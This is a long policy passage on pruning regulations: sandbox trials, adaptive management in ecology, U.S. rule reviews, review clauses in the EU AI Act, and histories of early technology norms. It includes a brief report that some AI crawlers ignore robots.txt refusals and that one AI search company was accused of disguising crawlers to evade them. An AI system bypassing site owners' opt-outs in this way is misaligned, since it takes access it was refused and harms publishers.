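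A waiver can still be useful for pruning, because it lets a government see what happens without a rule. Suppose 100 lenders ask for relief from a rule about how they explain refusals to customers. The regulator could choose 50 by lottery, suspend the rule for them for a year, and compare complaints, errors and discrimination in the two groups. If the results were about the same, it would have good evidence for repeal. If it gave waivers to the lenders with the best applications instead, it couldn't tell whether a good result came from the waiver or from having chosen good lenders. A ten-year waiver is also hard to defend as a trial, because the regulator could learn most of what the comparison would show well before it ended.

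### Project Glasswing

AI companies can run something like a sandbox themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this as the kind of test their model predicts. They say that when they first presented their research, many people found it implausible that companies would limit a release to learn about risks to society.

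Anthropic also had a simpler purpose, which was to let the organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before other people had similar tools. The delay could be worthwhile for this reason even if nobody learned anything new about the model. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

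The main difference from a public sandbox is that Anthropic, not a regulator, chose the participants, set the conditions and decided when to release a similar model more widely. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer that bears some of the harm may choose to run a trial, but it ignores most of the harm to everyone else. It therefore immediately releases some products that a regulator would test first, and keeps selling others that a regulator would withdraw. A voluntary trial by one company also doesn't restrain its competitors.

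People outside a private trial may learn little from it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but could not establish how much the model helped people find them. The organisations in the trial were in a good position to know. If they had been required to tell a regulator how many serious flaws they found and how long repairs took, officials could have used the information to plan for the next such model.

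### Rare, widespread and slow harms

A sandbox works well for finding problems that are common and appear quickly. If the savings agent makes a mistake for one customer in 100, a trial with 2,000 customers should produce about 20 mistakes, which is enough to start looking for causes. Officials can also find out whether people understand a warning, or whether a reporting form takes a company ten minutes or two days.

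The same trial would probably miss a rare disaster. If the agent empties one account in 50,000, there is a 96% chance that it will empty none among 2,000 customers. If five million people later use it, about 100 of them will lose their savings. A statistical rule of thumb is that when nothing has gone wrong for n customers, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 2,000 customers, that is 0.15%, or up to 7,500 emptied accounts among five million people. Combining 25 such trials would reduce that upper limit to 300, but only if the products were similar enough to fail in the same way.

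Some harms occur only at a large scale. If 2,000 customers have £1,000 each and the agent moves all their money on the same day, it withdraws £2 million, which a large bank would hardly notice. With five million customers it would withdraw £5 billion, which might cause a bank to fail. Running the small trial for longer would not reveal this danger. A regulator would learn more from simulating many agents reacting to the same news, although the result would depend on how well the simulation represented real banks and customers.

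To detect harms that appear slowly, regulators need a longer trial or continued reporting after it ends. A company that uses AI to approve five-year loans could finish a six-month trial before most of its bad loans had defaulted. The regulator could make the company report defaults for the next five years, but by then the company might have millions of borrowers, which would make the product harder to withdraw.

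## Adaptive management and whether agencies change course

If borrowers start to default three years after a sandbox trial, the regulator can respond only if it is collecting the figures and is willing to change the rule. Adaptive management tries to build both into a policy from the start by running it as a planned experiment, with monitoring and scheduled revision. Ecologists developed it in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and rivers, so there is a long record of whether agencies act on what they learn.

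### Managing as an experiment

The founding text of adaptive management is *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), edited by the ecologist C. S. Holling. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary from IIASA, the Austrian research institute where much of the work took place, describes how environmental projects go wrong when officials choose an expensive programme on poor information and the investment commits them to it. In Canada, spraying against an insect called the spruce budworm saved forests and jobs, but over the years it left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and every way out was costly.

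In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) turned the approach into a procedure. Managers write down rival hypotheses that fit past experience but predict different results from untried policies. They choose an action that will help distinguish between the hypotheses, monitor what happens, and revise both their beliefs and the policy.

Walters's main example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. The existing data fitted two hypotheses. One was that about the right number of fish were already escaping the nets to spawn, and the other was that catches would eventually be much larger if more fish spawned.

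Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, show how to weigh keeping a current policy against experimenting with a new one. Suppose a fishery can keep its current policy, which is worth 1 whether or not a larger stock would be better. Experimenting by letting more fish spawn is worth 0.5 if the current stock is best and 2 if a larger one would be better. If p is the chance that the current stock is best, the experiment has an expected value of 0.5p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 if p is below two-thirds.

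After each result, managers update p by Bayes' rule:

new p = pL/[pL + (1 − p)L′],

where L and L′ are the probabilities of that result under the two hypotheses. If both hypotheses predict the same result, L equals L′ and p never changes, however long the monitoring lasts.

Under passive adaptive management, an agency adopts its best single model and acts on it until the evidence contradicts it. The main danger is that the agency may never get the evidence that would show the model is wrong. Under active adaptive management, the agency chooses its actions partly to learn from them. Suppose an AI regulator receives few reports of serious malfunctions. Malfunctions may be rare, or companies may fail to notice or report them. A passive regulator that assumed they were rare could watch the low count for years without finding out. An active regulator might send auditors to ten companies, because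 auditors would find many more malfunctions if the second explanation were right.

Walters also found that small policy changes are usually a poor compromise, because they still annoy the industry but their effects are lost in background noise. This is a problem for a strategy built on light measures. If 100 serious AI malfunctions occur in a typical year, independently of one another, the totals for two years will typically differ by about 14 through chance alone. A measure that prevented 5% of them would be undetectable in one year's figures, but one that prevented 40% would probably show up. The objection is weaker for measures with directly visible results, such as a reporting duty.

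Walters and Holling favour experiments more when an agency manages many similar units, such as ten lakes. The agency can then try a doubtful policy on a few and leave the rest as they are. AI regulators could sometimes do this with companies or regions, provided that a product released in one place does not affect all the others.

### How often anyone completes the cycle

Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises he had joined over 20 years. Only seven led to large experiments, and only two of those were statistically well designed. Most of the others either vanished or kept refining computer models with no end in sight. Some agencies assumed that a detailed enough model would make the experiment unnecessary. AI regulators could make the same mistake by commissioning more and more studies of a measure instead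 of trying it.

Ten years later, in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, Walters counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had never run an experiment, and the few that had run one had serious trouble with monitoring. He attributed these failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a complicated programme.

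Walters championed large experiments and judged programmes by a demanding standard, but a broader review also found few complete cases of adaptive management. In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which 61 claimed to describe it in practice. Those 61 articles covered 54 projects, half of which had numerical results. Only 13 projects had published monitoring data and compared them with an explicit model of how the system worked, and most of those lasted ten years or less.

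The gap between 1,336 articles and 13 documented projects suggests that people recommend adaptive management much more often than they do it. But these figures don't give a failure rate, because Westgate and colleagues searched research articles in English and would have missed projects described only in agencies' own reports. Another 58 articles described projects that were just starting.

A legal duty to manage adaptively does not guarantee monitoring. California law required an adaptive approach to the state's marine protected areas, and many people took part in choosing the sites. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, says there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which areas, if any, are beneficial.

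### A failure in the Everglades

Dikes and canals changed the flow of water through the Florida Everglades, and the number of wading birds fell drastically. In 1983 Congress authorised tests of new water schedules for the national park, and in 1985 officials adopted the Rainfall Plan, which released water in as natural a pattern as possible.

The plan rested on one hypothesis, that the birds needed natural seasonal flows. Walters and Holling offered two others. Some birds might have moved north to the Carolinas because of changes there. Or they might have depended on shallow marshes at the edge of the Everglades, many of them since drained for farms and towns. If either was right, the birds would not recover, and monitoring inside the test area would not show why. To tell the explanations apart, officials would have had to monitor the Carolina colonies and restore some of the outlying marshes,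 a much larger and more contentious project.

The tests ran into a different problem in 1999, when federal wildlife officials concluded that continuing the experimental water deliveries would threaten the survival of another bird, the Cape Sable seaside sparrow. Walters had warned two years earlier that conflicts among ecological goals were becoming a bigger obstacle to experiments than conflicts with industry. There was plenty of research to draw on. Westgate and colleagues cite counts totaling more than 2,200 articles on the Everglades, but say that building this research into an adaptive plan took a huge amount of time and effort.

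### A success with ducks

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting seasons since 1995. It began with four models of the mallard population, as Johnson (2011) explains in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*. Each model paired one of two hypotheses about survival with one of two about breeding. Hunting might add to natural deaths, or it might partly replace them because some of the ducks shot would have died anyway. Breeding success might fall slightly or sharply as ducks became more numerous.

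The Service first gave each model a weight of 25%, then adjusted the weights every year by comparing the models' predictions with a population survey. As a simplified example, suppose two models start with equal weights and predict 8 million and 7 million ducks. If the survey finds 7.2 million, with a typical error of half a million, the second model's weight rises to about 77%.

By 2007 the evidence favoured the models in which hunting adds to natural deaths and crowding has only a weak effect on breeding. The Service's hunting policy became more conservative as a result, which completed the adaptive management cycle.

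Three things made this easier than in the Everglades. The rival models gave different forecasts of something officials already counted every year. The Service chose from a short list of restrictive, moderate and liberal seasons, which U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes as essentially unchanged since 1997. Hunting migratory birds is illegal unless the government authorises it, so officials could not avoid a decision by doing nothing. The seasons required new regulations every year until U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) changed how the government authorises them.

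The programme is passive, since the Service does not choose hunting seasons in order to learn from them. Johnson (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, expected an active version to do only slightly better. Unresolved disagreements over values, such as how to share out the harvest, are a more serious limit, and Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, considered them the greatest threat to the programme. Data on duck numbers cannot resolve these disagreements. AI regulators would have similar ones, and they would have nothing as easy to count as ducks.

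### Planned adaptation in US regulation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 initiatives by American regulators, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Five of them both committed in advance to reviewing a rule afresh and gathered new evidence for the review.

Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while others gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

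The most developed successful example was the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) programme for air-quality standards. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence, outside experts check it, and other officials then decide whether to propose a change. For particulates, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. Regulators first targeted visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest did the most harm.

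The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after opponents sued. Still, it changed many standards, relaxing some and tightening others. This is closer to pruning than most of the ecological cases are, although the agency adjusted limits rather than abolishing programmes.

In all five successful programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. Aviation shows why this matters. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made it independent after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. Authorities have since adopted over 80% of its recommendations.

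McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted such a system for itself. Officials worried that changing their minds would make them look weak, that companies would resist a rule that might soon disappear, and that reviews would use up money they needed for new rules. Companies may also prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. A portfolio of AI measures would therefore need a legislature or another outside body to require and fund the reviews.

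### Planning when to switch

Scheduled reviews can still come too late if the next option takes years to prepare. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat, 2013) addresses this by mapping sequences of options. Planners identify the conditions under which each option stops meeting its objective, called an adaptation tipping point. They then work out which options could replace it, when people must decide, and what to monitor in the meantime.

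Britain's Environment Agency took this approach in Thames Estuary 2100, its 2012 plan for protecting London from floods. The Thames Barrier has held back storm surges since 1982, and the agency expects it to need major changes or a replacement, such as a new barrier downstream, by about 2070. Since design and construction take decades, the agency wants a decision by 2040. Until then it monitors sea level and other indicators, and asks councils to keep land free for future defences.

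The decision point depends on both the threshold and the lead time. Suppose the barrier can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises 8 mm a year, it will rise 24 cm during construction, so the government must decide by the time the sea has risen 36 cm. At 12 mm a year, it must decide by the time the sea has risen 24 cm.

In 2023, after a ten-year review, the agency made the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier 15 years earlier, moving it to 2050. The plan will face a harder test around 2040, when a government has to commit billions of pounds to a barrier that later governments will open.

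The method is also better at spotting measures that have become too weak than at spotting those that were never useful. An AI reporting duty that never achieved anything might never reach a tipping point, so a portfolio would still need separate tests for dropping measures.

### Reviews in the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to check every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also evaluate parts of the act by August 2028 and the whole act by August 2029, and repeat both evaluations every four years.

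The European Commission can itself change some details of the EU AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object, normally within three months. It can adjust the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It can also add high-risk uses within the areas the act already covers, but adding a new area requires legislation.

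The Commission can also remove a high-risk use from the list, but it must show that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. A rule with a small benefit and a very high cost could have to stay, because removing it would lower protection slightly. The delegated powers are therefore better suited to updating the list than to pruning it.

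Because of the 2026 postponements, the first evaluations will also have little to assess. By August 2028, the duties for most high-risk uses will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI built into regulated products will just be starting. The Commission will also have to evaluate its own AI Office, although a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangers from general-purpose models. By McCray and colleagues' standard, the act commits to review but may lack the evidence for it, at least the first time.

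### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

AI developers can review their own conduct much faster. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. The estimate's confidence interval included values above and below that threshold. Someone also had to judge whether METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, was the right baseline and how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

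Anthropic made the final judgement itself, basing it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had concluded that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can read METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning.

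The finding did not delay the company's stock market listing, and its shares began trading nine days later. METR could criticise Anthropic's judgement but not order a response. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can amend it.

The case is encouraging about speed, since an outside assessment and a public admission came within a week of each other, but less so about consequences. Aviation investigators can publish their findings without the airline's permission, and a separate regulator can ground the aircraft. METR depended on Anthropic for its data and for permission to publish them, and there was no regulator to act on its findings.

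### How often to review AI rules

Kolt and colleagues' figure of four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute gives a rough idea of how much could change between reviews.

| Review | Interval | Growth in training compute if the trend continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US air-quality standards | 5 years | about 1,000 to 3,100 times |
| EU AI Act as a whole | 4 years | about 260 to 630 times |
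| EU lists of prohibited and high-risk uses | 1 year | 4 to 5 times |
| A six-monthly review | 6 months | 2 to 2.2 times |

Rules become outdated at different rates. A form for reporting accidents might work well for a decade, while a list of dangerous-capability tests could be obsolete within months. Agencies should decide how often to review each rule by how fast the facts behind it change. They should also review a rule after a serious accident or an unexpected test result, as aviation investigators do.

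Lead times matter more for AI than for the Thames because AI capabilities can grow exponentially. If a dangerous capability doubles every six months and a regulator needs 18 months to respond, the regulator must start when the capability is at one-eighth of the intolerable level. If progress becomes twice as fast, the regulator must start at one sixty-fourth, when the danger may be too small to measure. Preparing the response in advance would help more than reviewing the evidence more often.

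Frequent reviews also use agencies' limited time and money. The ecological record suggests starting fewer measures, funding monitoring for each from the start, and making them large enough to have detectable effects. An independent body should publish the evidence, and the law should specify what happens if officials ignore it.

Without such arrangements, the case for starting many measures is much weaker. In the earlier two-period example, a rule that was 80% recoverable had to prevent more than 2 units of early harm if the government always repealed useless rules. If the government repeals only a quarter of them, the rule must prevent more than 8 units, almost as much as if nothing were recoverable. Nobody knows what fraction of useless AI rules would be repealed, but a quarter is not obviously too pessimistic. Only five of the 32 initiatives McCray and colleagues examined both gathered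 new evidence and used it to revise rules.

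## Early norms for earlier technologies: which lasted

Even in a country that rarely reviews its measures, an early measure can matter if later lawmakers copy it. Scientists, engineers and governments proposed norms for many technologies before anyone knew what effects those technologies would have. Some of those norms still shape what people do half a century later, while others disappeared within a few years or survive only on paper. The value of starting measures early depends partly on why some norms lasted and others didn't.

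### Why famous examples mislead

People who favour early norms often cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering or the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which are famous partly because the norms they set lasted. Suppose people propose 100 early norms and ten of them last. If later writers remember nine of those ten and only nine of the other ninety, half of the norms they remember will have lasted, although only 10% of all the proposed norms did.

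People can forget failures quickly. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history of the privacy codes that the internet industry set up between 1997 and about 2007, complains that people debating new codes knew little about what had happened to the old ones.

Comparing norms from the same field reduces this bias, because those norms face similar companies, regulators and public attitudes. Some bias remains, since the best-documented failures are also famous, and a proposal abandoned on a mailing list may have left no record. The comparison therefore can't give a success rate. It also can't isolate why one norm lasted and another didn't, because two norms in the same field usually differ in several ways.

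A norm's survival also doesn't prove that it works. Everyone will obey a rule that forbids something nobody can do. A rule can also become a dormant measure, which nobody uses or enforces but which remains on paper and may later be revived.

### Privacy principles that spread and standards that failed

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by advisers to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, proposed a code of Fair Information Practices. Under the code, organisations should keep no secret systems of personal records, keep their data reliable and guard against its misuse. People should be able to see and correct their records, and to stop an organisation from using them for a new purpose without consent.

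Congress drew on the code when it passed the Privacy Act of 1974 (*History of the Privacy Act of 1974*), but applied the act only to federal agencies. The OECD adopted similar guidelines in 1980. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, writes that European privacy laws follow those guidelines closely. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, finds that countries have agreed since the late 1970s that fair information practices are the core of privacy policy. But a British committee had proposed similar principles in 1972, and Sweden passed a national data law in 1973, so later laws might have looked much the same without the American report.

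The principles also lost some of their content as they spread. American companies reduced them to "notice and choice", under which a company publishes a privacy policy and lets people opt out of some uses of their data. In 2000 the FTC endorsed this version, which doesn't limit what companies may collect. Cranor cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read, just once, the policy of every website she visits.

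The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an attempt to let browsers read websites' privacy policies for visitors. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, published it in 2002. A website would describe its privacy practices in a standard code, and the visitor's browser would compare them with the visitor's preferences. Website owners only had to put some files on their servers.

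Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 blocked some cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, unless the site had an acceptable P3P summary. Companies therefore had a reason to post a summary, but not to make it accurate. Cranor and her colleagues collected summaries from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same faulty text from a Microsoft help page and several blogs. Amazon's summary consisted of the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook at one point used "HONK". Both avoided the block because Internet Explorer checked only for codes on a list of bad ones.

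*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) explains that too few software makers supported P3P 1.1 for W3C to finish it as a standard. W3C retired it in 2018. W3C's lawyer, Rigo Wenning, told Out-Law News that P3P failed because browser makers did not support it. Cranor puts more weight on incentives, since government pressure on the industry had eased by 2002 and no regulator had publicly enforced a P3P policy by June 2012.

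The history of Do Not Track supports Cranor's explanation. Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to every website to say that its user did not want companies to track them. W3C began work on it in 2011, and by 2018 all the major browsers could send it (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018), but few websites acted on it. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, walked out of the negotiations in 2013 (Consumer Watchdog, *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*). The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), specifies how to send the signal but not what a website must do when it receives one. W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because adoption had not proceeded (Jia, 2019).

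A very similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has since succeeded. Proposed in 2020 by a coalition of researchers, browser makers and publishers, it lets people tell websites not to sell or share their data. California requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid legal request. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) lists five enforcement cases, from Sephora in 2022 to Disney and a sports streaming company in 2026.

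By August 2026 more than 385,000 websites had declared that they honoured Global Privacy Control, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a technical review. Amazon received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of targeted advertising in 2025, most of them from visits with the signal switched on. From January 2027 California will require every browser to offer the signal. In August 2026 the state's privacy regulator voted to advance new rules on such signals (Alston & Bird, 2026).

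When one W3C reviewer asked how Global Privacy Control differed from Do Not Track, another replied that the new signal has a law attached to it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* also attributes the failure of Do Not Track to a lack of enforcement. The two cases are unusually similar, but the law is not the only difference between them. Global Privacy Control is simpler and requires less of websites, which can honour it and still track visitors for their own purposes. Its designers also knew the history of Do Not Track, so the abandoned standard may have been useful as a prototype.

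### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the voluntary moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and decided that research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976.

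The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment. P1 meant ordinary good practice, while P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria. At the EK2 level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

The guidelines were burdensome, and they may have delayed the evidence that they were too strict. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes in a memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to measure the risks. He spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. In the memoir's foreword, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee for this research, estimates that the caution set the field back by two or three years at most.

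NIH also enforced the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without permission. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), and made it harder for him to get new ones. Scientists without federal funding had no such reason to comply, but companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent NIH their plans for review.

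As experience showed that the research was not unusually dangerous, NIH relaxed the guidelines, rapidly in the early 1980s. The National Library of Medicine says the guidelines had always provided for amendment. Walters thinks the 1976 version lacked a clear process for timely revision, so proposals to relax it could look like attempts to break it. Both can be right, because permission to amend a rule doesn't oblige anyone to review it by a certain date. NIH eventually pruned its rules without a sunset clause, but it had a standing committee for the purpose and a director who gave the subject extraordinary attention.

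The committee itself was harder to prune. In 1980 and 1981 several of Asilomar's organisers wanted NIH to abolish it and make the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept the committee, which later began reviewing gene therapy. Its expertise was useful there, though critics could fairly say it had outlived its original purpose.

The guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding. In June 2026 slides, NIH (2026) said they had been the foundation of biosafety practice for 50 years. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains that the agency published a draft replacement in August and took comments until 19 October. According to a table of changes from NIH (2026), the draft would also cover natural pathogens, stop covering genetically modified plants, and let one member of a local safety committee approve some low-risk experiments.

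### The 14-day limit and the declaration on cloning

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) recounts that Warnock defended a fixed number because "everyone can count up to 14". Inspectors can check a time limit against a laboratory's records, which is much easier than judging an embryo's moral status.

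For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not restrict scientists, because nobody could grow an embryo for that long. Perfect compliance before 2016 is therefore no evidence that the rule changed anyone's behaviour. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped to stay within the limit. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that techniques developed since then make it feasible to grow embryos for more than two weeks.

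The limit has begun to loosen. Progress Educational Trust reports that in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence scientists in many countries, relaxed its recommendation to follow the rule. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended that Parliament extend the limit. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, was carrying out a major review. Warnock's limit has lasted for a decade since technology made it possible to reach. Supporters can see this as a success, since the limit gave people time to debate. Scientists who want to study early miscarriage can reply that the limit was chosen before such research was possible and has held back useful work.

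The UN Declaration on Human Cloning had much less influence. France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001 to ban reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby that is a genetic copy of another person. Nearly every government opposed reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The two sides could not agree, so in March 2005 the General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions.

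Britain, which allowed research cloning, immediately said the declaration would not affect its policy. No UN body monitors compliance, and no treaty has followed. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but under their own laws, some of which are older than the declaration. The UN might have achieved more by passing the narrower ban that most governments already supported.

### Two space treaties

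The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft of the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, and it took effect in October 1967. It forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. More than 110 countries have joined, including all the major space powers.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was easy to accept because bombs in orbit had few advantages over missiles on the ground, and neither side could be sure of reaching the Moon first. Within weeks of the treaty taking effect, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was developing a weapon that would enter orbit. He argued that this did not break the treaty, because the weapon would descend before completing a full circuit. The treaty survived partly because the United States chose to read it narrowly.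 In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 came from the same UN committee. It calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system to govern mining once mining becomes feasible. American diplomats helped negotiate it, but companies and supporters of space settlement campaigned against it, and the United States never signed. Russia and China have not joined either. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, leaving 17 members.

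Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Moon Agreement burdened its members much at first, since nobody could mine the Moon in 1979. But countries that hoped to mine it later could foresee a heavy burden under the Moon Agreement. The Outer Space Treaty was vague about mining, which made it easier to keep but left more unsettled. The United States and several other countries have since passed laws that let their companies own what they extract.

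### robots.txt and the Audio Home Recording Act

In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a convention for crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages. Crawlers sometimes overloaded the small servers of the time. Under the convention, a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should avoid in a file on the site called robots.txt. The file can't block anything, so the convention works only if the people who run crawlers choose to follow it.

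Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit. The main search engines followed these files for years without any formal standard. They had good reason to, because they needed the cooperation of website owners, who wanted visitors. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published an official version of the standard only in 2022.

AI companies have weakened this bargain. They collect pages to train models or answer questions, and a user who gets an answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from. Many publishers now use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers, but some crawlers ignore it. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get around these refusals, which Perplexity disputed. Publishers also can't easily use the file to allow search but not training. The IETF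 set up a group in 2025 to develop a vocabulary for such preferences.

A law can lose its purpose even faster than a voluntary convention, as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies, and agreed on a compromise with electronics makers. Under the act, digital recorders must let people copy an original but not a copy. Manufacturers also pay the music industry a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank tapes and discs.

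People started copying music on computers instead of the digital recorders covered by the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the act because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. Congress had deliberately exempted general-purpose computers, so this gap was not just a failure to predict the future. The act is still in force but has little left to regulate.

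### A French rule that revived

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed the French government's plan, called SAFARI, to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The scandal led to a data protection law in January 1978. One of its articles forbade public bodies and companies from making decisions that judge a person's behaviour solely from an automated profile.

The European Union copied the idea into its 1995 data protection directive. The directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based only on automated processing that evaluated things such as their work performance or creditworthiness. Courts rarely applied the right, and companies could often avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and kept the right in Article 22.

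A German woman then brought a case that revived the rule on automated decisions. A lender had refused her a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and left decisions to lenders. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not be responsible for the decision.

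The French idea took 45 years to have this effect. Someone who reviewed the rule in 2000 might well have dropped it, since hardly anyone used it, and a sunset clause would have made that more likely. This is a real drawback of pruning. Keeping the text in an archive would have preserved the idea, but the woman would have had no legal right to rely on in court.

Dormant rules also have drawbacks. Credit agencies had built their businesses over decades in which nobody applied this rule to them, although the 1995 directive gave them some warning by explicitly mentioning creditworthiness. A legislature may prefer to decide such questions itself rather than leave them to a court interpreting an old text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to use automated decisions to enter into contracts.

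### The cases side by side

| Norm | Proposer | Cost of compliance | Who maintained it | First serious test | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair Information Practices, 1973 | US government advisers | Moderate: notices, access, corrections | Nobody at first, then the OECD and privacy regulators | Privacy Act of 1974, which left out companies | Basis of many privacy laws |
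| P3P, 2002 | W3C | Low: files on a server | W3C until 2006 | Sites post false summaries to avoid cookie blocking | Retired |
| Do Not Track, 2011 | Privacy researchers, then W3C | Low for browsers, high for advertisers | W3C until 2019 | Advertisers leave the talks, 2013 | Abandoned, but a similar signal has legal force |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Scientists, then NIH | High at first: special laboratories and approvals | NIH and its committee | Cline's experiments, 1980 | In force, with a replacement in draft |
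| 14-day limit, 1984 | Warnock's committee | None until about 2016 | HFEA in Britain | Embryos reach day 13, 2016 | In force in Britain, under review |
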